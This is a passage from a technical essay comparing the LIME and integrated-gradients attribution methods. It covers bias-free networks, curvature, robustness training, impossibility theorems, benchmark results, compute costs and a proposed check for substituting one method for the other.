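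The linearity measure may also overstate the gain from weight decay. The error is in logit units, so halving every logit halves the error. It also halves every score but leaves every ranking unchanged. Since weight decay shrinks the weights, some of the apparent gain in linearity could come from smaller logits. Dividing the error by the spread of the logit on each plane would remove this effect. The gain is probably not all an artefact, because with the strongest weight decay, accuracy on Electricity fell to 76.9%, more than halfway to the linear model's accuracy.

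The slope can also be very wrong when the error in the output is small. The function $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative varies between 0 and 2. Such wiggles barely affect the error of a fit to outputs, but the penalty discourages them because it compares gradients directly.

Finally, the planes cover the wrong region. Each passes through three data points and generally contains neither the baseline nor LIME's altered copies. A network can be nearly linear among real customers but strongly nonlinear between them and an all-zero customer.

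### Networks that are linear only along rays

One kind of network is exactly linear on the line that integrated gradients use. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, consider networks in which scaling the input scales the output by the same factor:

$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x)\quad\text{for all }\alpha\ge 0 .$$

A rectified network has this property if it has no bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), because matrix multiplication, ReLU, average pooling and maximum pooling all preserve scaling. The property holds for the logit but not after a softmax, which does not preserve scaling.

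Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_u$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. The gradient is therefore constant along the ray from zero to the input, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline reduce to gradient times input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_u=x_u\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_u}.$$

A single gradient then gives the exact integral. More generally, if scaling the input by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, integrated gradients equal the gradient times the input, divided by $k$.

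Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet networks with and without bias terms and measured the average relative difference between gradient times input and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Without biases | Difference, with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
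| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases is therefore a simple way to make two gradient methods agree, but it doesn't guarantee that they agree with LIME. For example, a bias-free network can compute the maximum of two non-negative inputs as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, the gradient is $(1,0)$ along the whole path, so integrated gradients give $(2,0)$. Large-bandwidth LIME gives $(1.5,\,0.5)$, because the second input raises the output when the first is absent.

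Moving the input closer to the baseline doesn't help either. At $(0.2,0.1)$, the scores are $(0.2,0)$ and $(0.15,0.05)$, in the same proportions as before. The disagreement shrinks only as fast as the scores do, whereas for smooth functions it usually shrinks faster.

The two methods can also disagree in the reverse case, when the function is linear at the corners but not on the diagonal. Let $f=x_1+x_2+x_1^2x_2-x_1x_2$, with baseline 0 and both inputs equal to 1. The last two terms cancel at every corner, so LIME's surrogate fits perfectly and gives $(1,1)$ at any bandwidth. Integrated gradients give $(\tfrac76,\tfrac56)$.

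This limits what we can expect from training a network so that local surrogates fit it well. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) measures that fit by the error of a linear explanation on inputs around the one being explained. An accompanying workshop paper, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019), adds a penalty based on this error to the training loss. Training with LIME's neighbourhoods also improved the explanations from MAPLE, another surrogate method, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data. Integrated gradients, however, depend on a region that neither surrogate necessarily samples.

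### Low curvature and robustness

The bound on the gap between LIME and integrated gradients depends on how much the gradient varies, which training for low curvature aims to reduce. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the relative difference between a network's gradients at nearby points is smaller when its curvature is lower.

The word "nearby" is the difficulty. Suppose the gradient changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance everywhere in the box between baseline and input. Two points in the box are at most $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ apart, so their gradients differ by at most $C\lVert x-x'\rVert$. Putting this into the patch version of the earlier bound gives, at large bandwidth,

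$$|\beta^f_j-\mathrm{IG}(J_j)|\le C\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\,D_j ,$$

where $D_j$ is the distance that the pixels of patch $j$ move. For the 299 by 299 photograph used earlier to illustrate that bound, a guaranteed gap below 0.1 needs $C$ below about 0.00001. Halving the curvature halves the guaranteed gap, but halving every pixel's difference from the baseline reduces it to a quarter.

Limiting the size of the gradient, as opposed to its variation, gives no useful guarantee. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network never changes by more than the distance the input moves. The maximum of two inputs meets this condition, but LIME and integrated gradients disagree on it. *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2022) found that when such networks were trained with a loss from optimal transport theory, the plain gradient map was equivalent to SmoothGrad's.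 Both methods use gradients only at or near the input. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tests 1-Lipschitz networks for a different property, whether contradictory predictions receive different explanations.

Adversarial training has a similar local focus. It trains a network on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) applied it to three image datasets. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of the full range. A pixel of medium brightness is over a hundred times that distance from a black baseline.

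The researchers' adversarially trained networks gave integrated gradients that were sparser and changed less when noise was added to the picture. However, the explanations changed more relative to changes in the logits. On FMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, this measure of instability rose from 7.26 to 9.19. The researchers reduced it to 8.56 by also blurring the network's intermediate feature maps. They did not compare integrated gradients with LIME and leave open whether their results extend to LIME and SHAP.

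*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares explanations with each other, but only gradient-based ones. On ImageNet, it measures the distance between integrated gradients from a fixed baseline and integrated gradients from the nearest point where the predicted class changes. The distance was 17.07 for an ordinary network and between 0.69 and 1.74 for three robust ones. Like the error on the planes, this distance depends on the size of the scores. If the robust networks have smaller gradients, that alone would explain part of the drop, whether or not the patterns in the maps are more alike.

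Research on text classifiers suggests that curvature may not be the only cause of disagreement. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) trains classifiers with regularisation to reduce disagreement between saliency methods. It finds low agreement on examples that the model learned easily, and suggests that such examples have many adequate explanations. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) finds that higher learning rates reduce curvature and that, on the same networks, explanation methods tend to be robust to attack, although two methods can both be stable and still give different scores.

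Nobody appears to have measured agreement between LIME and integrated gradients on networks trained for low curvature or robustness. To do so, one could train the same image architecture several times, with increasing amounts of adversarial training or curvature penalty. One would then compute both explanations of the logit for every image with matched settings, repeating LIME to measure its noise. Since robust training also lowers accuracy (from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 in Bhusal et al.), the comparison should include ordinary networks of matching accuracy, for example from earlier in training.

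The experiment could measure linearity in the right region at almost no extra cost. LIME already records the network's output on every altered copy, and the averaged plane predicts that output as

$$f(x')+\sum_j z_j\,\mathrm{IG}(J_j).$$

The share of output variation that this prediction explains does not depend on the size of the logits. If greater linearity makes the methods agree more, agreement should rise with this share, including in networks trained with weight decay.

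## Does agreement show that an explanation is right?

LIME and integrated gradients agree exactly on every linear function, but even then both can mislead a reader. For example, if the baseline is black, both give a black patch a score of zero, no matter how large the function's coefficients are in that patch. Zero is the correct contribution relative to black, but a reader may take it to mean that the network's output doesn't depend on the patch. Checking an explanation therefore requires changing something and measuring the effect.

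### Sentiment features in GPT-2

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed made such measurements inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers like these features because many respond to one recognisable thing in the text. This autoencoder had 32,768 features and took its input from layer 7 of the model.

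They trained two classifiers to predict whether a film review was positive from these features at the last token of a sentence. The linear one was right 76% of the time. The other, which had a hidden layer of 32 rectified units and used only 116 of the features, was right 74% of the time. They explained both with SHAP (the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP), integrated gradients, and a single gradient multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline.

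On the linear classifier, the three methods gave identical scores, as they must. On the nonlinear one, the rank correlation was 0.62 between SHAP and integrated gradients, 0.80 between integrated gradients and the single gradient, and 0.42 between SHAP and the single gradient.

Xie and Al-Moubayed raised the activity of one feature at a time (steering) and recorded how much GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" changed relative to its logit for "awful". For the nonlinear classifier, the sizes of the SHAP and integrated gradients scores each had a correlation of only 0.28 with the sizes of these effects. No method significantly predicted the direction of the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for measuring effects.

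The conclusion is sensible, but the results for the linear classifier suggest that the attribution methods are not the main problem. Their scores describe that classifier exactly, yet correlated with the steering effects at only 0.26. The steering effects are measured on GPT-2's own output, and a classifier can rely on features that accompany positive reviews but that GPT-2 does not use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful".

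Averaging weakened the match further. Each feature's score was an average over 2,000 sentences, which for the linear classifier is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j-\mu_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient, $\bar x_j$ the feature's mean over those sentences and $\mu_j$ its mean over 100 training sentences. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so $\bar x_j-\mu_j$ is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to a coin toss. Such scores could hardly predict a direction. The plain coefficients $w_j$, without the random factor, correlated with the direction at 0.41.

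SHAP has the same problem on the nonlinear classifier. Swapping a sentence with a background sentence reverses the sign of every score, so the scores average to about zero. All the methods also used the same 100 background sentences, so they shared the same sampling error, which can raise their agreement with each other but not with GPT-2.

Scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation, but they also matched poorly. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores with the effect of switching off each active feature across 100 sentences. The average correlation for importance was 0.20 with the linear classifier and 0.08 with the nonlinear one. For direction, the averages were 0.14 and 0.09.

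The positive results were fragile too. When the researchers steered at every token instead of only the last, no correlation for the nonlinear classifier remained significant. Across ten random draws of 20 features, none of 150 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

They also edited sentences so that they knew what caused a change in sentiment. When they appended a clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that a deletion has a small effect on each of many features. Position may also matter, since the appended sentiment word is always next to the final token, where the classifiers read the features.

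The study tested only one layer of one small model on one task. It did not include LIME, and its SHAP scores for the nonlinear classifier came from a DeepLIFT-based method, which passes differences in activity back through the network instead of fitting a surrogate to masked inputs. The study shows that scores can agree and still fail to predict what a larger system does, but it provides little evidence about how well LIME or integrated gradients explain the function they are applied to.

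### Small changes to the input

Even when the scores explain the right function, they may not answer the user's question. A loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower some quantity, and a hospital may want to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about the model's output near the actual input. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a large class of methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

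The theorem covers methods with two properties. One is completeness. The other, which they call linearity, requires that if the model is a sum of one-variable functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The baseline value of the feature lies outside the range of values that the user asks about. If the baseline is a set of examples, some of them must lie outside it.
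- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Networks of rectified units meet this condition for piecewise-linear behaviour.

Suppose a user must decide from the scores alone which of two behaviours the model has near the input. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of detecting the second behaviour in any model that has it, and the specificity the lowest probability of correctly accepting the first. Then

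$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores achieves equality.

The proof builds two models with opposite behaviour and the same scores. With one feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, these two piecewise-linear functions are enough:

| Feature value | Rising function | Falling function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
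| 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

By completeness, integrated gradients give the feature a score of 0.5 in both cases. But increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second. The same construction works for any pair of local behaviours and any score, because the pieces far from the input can be chosen to produce that score.

Bilodeau and colleagues place LIME outside the theorem because it lacks completeness. But the LIME they define adds Gaussian noise to the input, so it samples nearby values. LIME with masks sets each feature to either its input value or its baseline value. In the example, it evaluates both functions only at 0 and 1, where their outputs are identical, so its coefficients are the same for both functions at any bandwidth and with any penalty.

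The same reasoning extends to many features. The proof uses only models that are sums of one-variable functions. On such models, LIME with masks returns the same scores as a complete method, apart from shrinkage by the penalty, because its lack of completeness appears only when features interact. The impossibility result therefore holds for LIME with masks too. LIME and integrated gradients agree on these models up to that shrinkage, but their scores give no information about the models' local behaviour.

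This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be milder in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also study the average case. For functions $ax^n-x$ with a normally distributed $a$, they find that the sign of a complete and linear score contradicts the slope at $x=1$ more than a quarter of the time. But their calculation assumes that the baseline's average is zero. With $n=2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, which meets their stated conditions, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases.

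They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test inputs. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the presence or direction of an effect. SHAP and 20-step integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and the noise version of LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. On images every method was near chance, even the gradient, which doesn't satisfy completeness, so completeness can't explain those results. The image features were single pixels, which are much smaller than the superpixels LIME normally scores.

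For very small changes, the gradient at the input is enough. A Riemann sum that ends at the input already includes that gradient, so a user can save it before averaging. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model directly. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing any of ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 evaluations detect an effect over 90% of the time and give no false alarms. Testing the effect of setting a patch to its baseline values takes only one evaluation, or 60 to test each patch in a picture with 60 patches.

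### No linear explanation is best everywhere

A theorem by Han and colleagues limits what any single explanation can do, whichever method produces it. Let $\ell(f,g,x)$ measure how far an explanation $g$ is from the network $f$ at the input $x$, and let

$$d=\min_g\max_x \ell(f,g,x)$$

be the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least $d$. The proof is short. By the definition of $d$, every linear function has an error of at least $d$ at some input, and a neighbourhood that includes this input is enough.

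For example, the network $\min(1,\,0.8x_1+0.6x_2)$, with inputs between 0 and 1, outputs 0 at $(0,0)$ and 1 at both $(5/7,5/7)$ and $(1,1)$. A straight line between the outputs at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ would give $5/7$ at $(5/7,5/7)$, which is $2/7$ too low. Because of this gap, every linear function has an absolute error of at least $1/7$, or about 0.143, at one or more of the three points.

The function $\tfrac17+\tfrac47x_1+\tfrac37x_2$ achieves that minimum, and its slopes are exactly the integrated gradients. LIME's large-bandwidth surrogate, $0.1+0.6x_1+0.4x_2$, fits the masks better, erring by only 0.1 there, but it errs by 0.2 at $(0.5,1)$, which no mask produces. Each set of coefficients is the best fit for a different set of inputs, so neither is wrong.

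Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until the user has specified a neighbourhood. The same applies to tests that rank explanation methods by altering the input, because the choice of alteration largely determines which method ranks best. This is why setting features to zero and adding noise favoured different methods in their experiments.

### Both methods on the same images

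*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows this effect for LIME and integrated gradients themselves. Its benchmark compares a new attribution method, introduced in the paper, with many existing ones on 565 ImageNet photographs and three networks. LIME used 80 superpixels and its usual settings, which replace each removed superpixel with its average colour. Integrated gradients started from a black image and used 20 steps on VGG-16 and 100 on the other two networks.

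One test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and averages the logit of the correct class over the first 20% of removals. Another sums the scores in 39-by-39-pixel squares and removes whole squares, starting with the highest total. Both tests replace removed pixels with an average value, and a lower result is better.

| Network | Removal | Integrated gradients | LIME | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
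| VGG-16 | Pixels | 11.89 | 12.62 | 10.96 |
| VGG-16 | Squares | 6.44 | 5.79 | 6.47 |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 5.83 | 5.99 | 5.91 |
| ResNet-50 | Squares | 4.95 | 4.76 | 5.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixels | 7.93 | 7.68 | 8.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | Squares | 5.71 | 5.38 | 6.03 |

On the two convolutional networks, integrated gradients did better when the test removed pixels and LIME did better when it removed squares. This fits their formats, because integrated gradients score single pixels and LIME scores whole superpixels. On the transformer, LIME did better on both tests. The differences on ResNet-50 are small enough that the confidence intervals overlap.

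The plain gradient did better than both methods in the pixel-removal test on VGG-16, and other methods did better still. A variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, reached 7.89. So two methods could agree and both do worse than a third.

The benchmark also includes the pointing game, scored against the object's exact outline instead of a box. On VGG-16, LIME succeeded for 97% of pictures and integrated gradients for 77%. But LIME gives its top score to a whole superpixel, and the test counts a hit if any part of that superpixel touches the object. KernelSHAP also scores superpixels, and when the researchers repeated the test on the transformer with one random pixel from its top region, KernelSHAP no longer ranked first.

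None of these figures measures agreement between LIME and integrated gradients. The two used different baselines, and each method received its own score.

### What the substitution saves

Integrated gradients can stand in for LIME if they give the same explanation, whether or not that explanation is right. The advantage of replacing LIME is that integrated gradients take less computation. A gradient with respect to the input requires a forward and a backward pass, together roughly two to three times the work of computing one output. So 20 gradients take about as much work as 40 to 60 outputs, around a twentieth of the work for LIME's 1,000.

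The saving shrinks to between three- and fivefold if the network needs 100 steps, and it nearly disappears at 300.

Timings from *Playing the Network Backward* suggest that integrated gradients has a smaller speed advantage over LIME in practice. On the transformer, one gradient took 0.02 seconds, and KernelSHAP took 6.71 seconds for about 2,200 outputs, or 0.003 seconds each. At those rates, LIME's 1,000 outputs would take 3 seconds, while integrated gradients would take 0.4 seconds with 20 gradients or 2 seconds with 100. Processing altered copies of the input in batches reduces the time per output, and batching the gradients could restore some of the advantage.

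### A check before substituting

Integrated gradients are a reasonable candidate to replace LIME when the user has access to gradients, wants to know which patches LIME would highlight, and can use LIME's replacement image as the baseline. They are poorly suited to estimating the sizes of LIME's coefficients. The two methods shared only about half of their top five patches on Inception-v3, so the substitution is worth testing on the network in question.

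The first part of the test compares the rankings. For each of perhaps 100 typical inputs, the user runs LIME twice with different random seeds, computes integrated gradients with the same baseline, output and superpixels, and compares the top five patches. If integrated gradients overlap with a LIME run about as much as the two LIME runs overlap with each other, a user who only looks at the highlighted patches loses little by using integrated gradients instead of LIME. If the two LIME runs disagree, LIME needs more perturbed copies of each input before the comparison.

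The second part works on individual inputs and needs far fewer outputs than LIME. Evaluate the network on about 50 random masks and subtract the averaged plane's prediction:

$$r(z)=f(x(z))-f(x')-\sum_j z_j\,\mathrm{IG}(J_j).$$

The standard deviation $s$ of this residual limits how far apart the two explanations can be. Let $\Delta_j$ be LIME's coefficient for patch $j$ minus its integrated gradients, and recode each mask entry as $+1$ or $-1$ by setting $e_j=2z_j-1$. At large bandwidth, $\Delta_j=2\,\mathbb E[r\,e_j]$. The $e_j$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the squares of $\mathbb E[r\,e_j]$ cannot add up to more than the variance of $r$. Hence

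$$\sum_j\Delta_j^2\le 4s^2 .$$

Therefore, $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta_k$ can differ by at most $2\sqrt2\,s$, or about $2.8s$. If the integrated gradients of two patches differ by more than this, large-bandwidth LIME must rank the patches in the same order. For example, with $s=0.03$, patches that score 0.30 and 0.20 must keep their order. With 50 masks, the estimate of $s$ is typically within about 10% if the residuals are roughly normal, so the gap between scores should exceed the bound by some margin.

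The guarantee is conservative. For the saturating network above, $s$ is 0.102, so the scores would have to differ by 0.29 for the guarantee to apply. They differ by only 0.14, yet LIME ranks the two features in the same order. The default bandwidth also changes the limit somewhat, and a much smaller bandwidth makes the limit unusable because LIME then depends on copies that fair coin flips almost never produce.

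The check uses 20 gradients and 50 extra outputs per picture, which takes about as much compute as 100 outputs, or a tenth of a default LIME run. The user can then run LIME only on the pictures where the patches ranked around fifth have scores too close for the check to separate.
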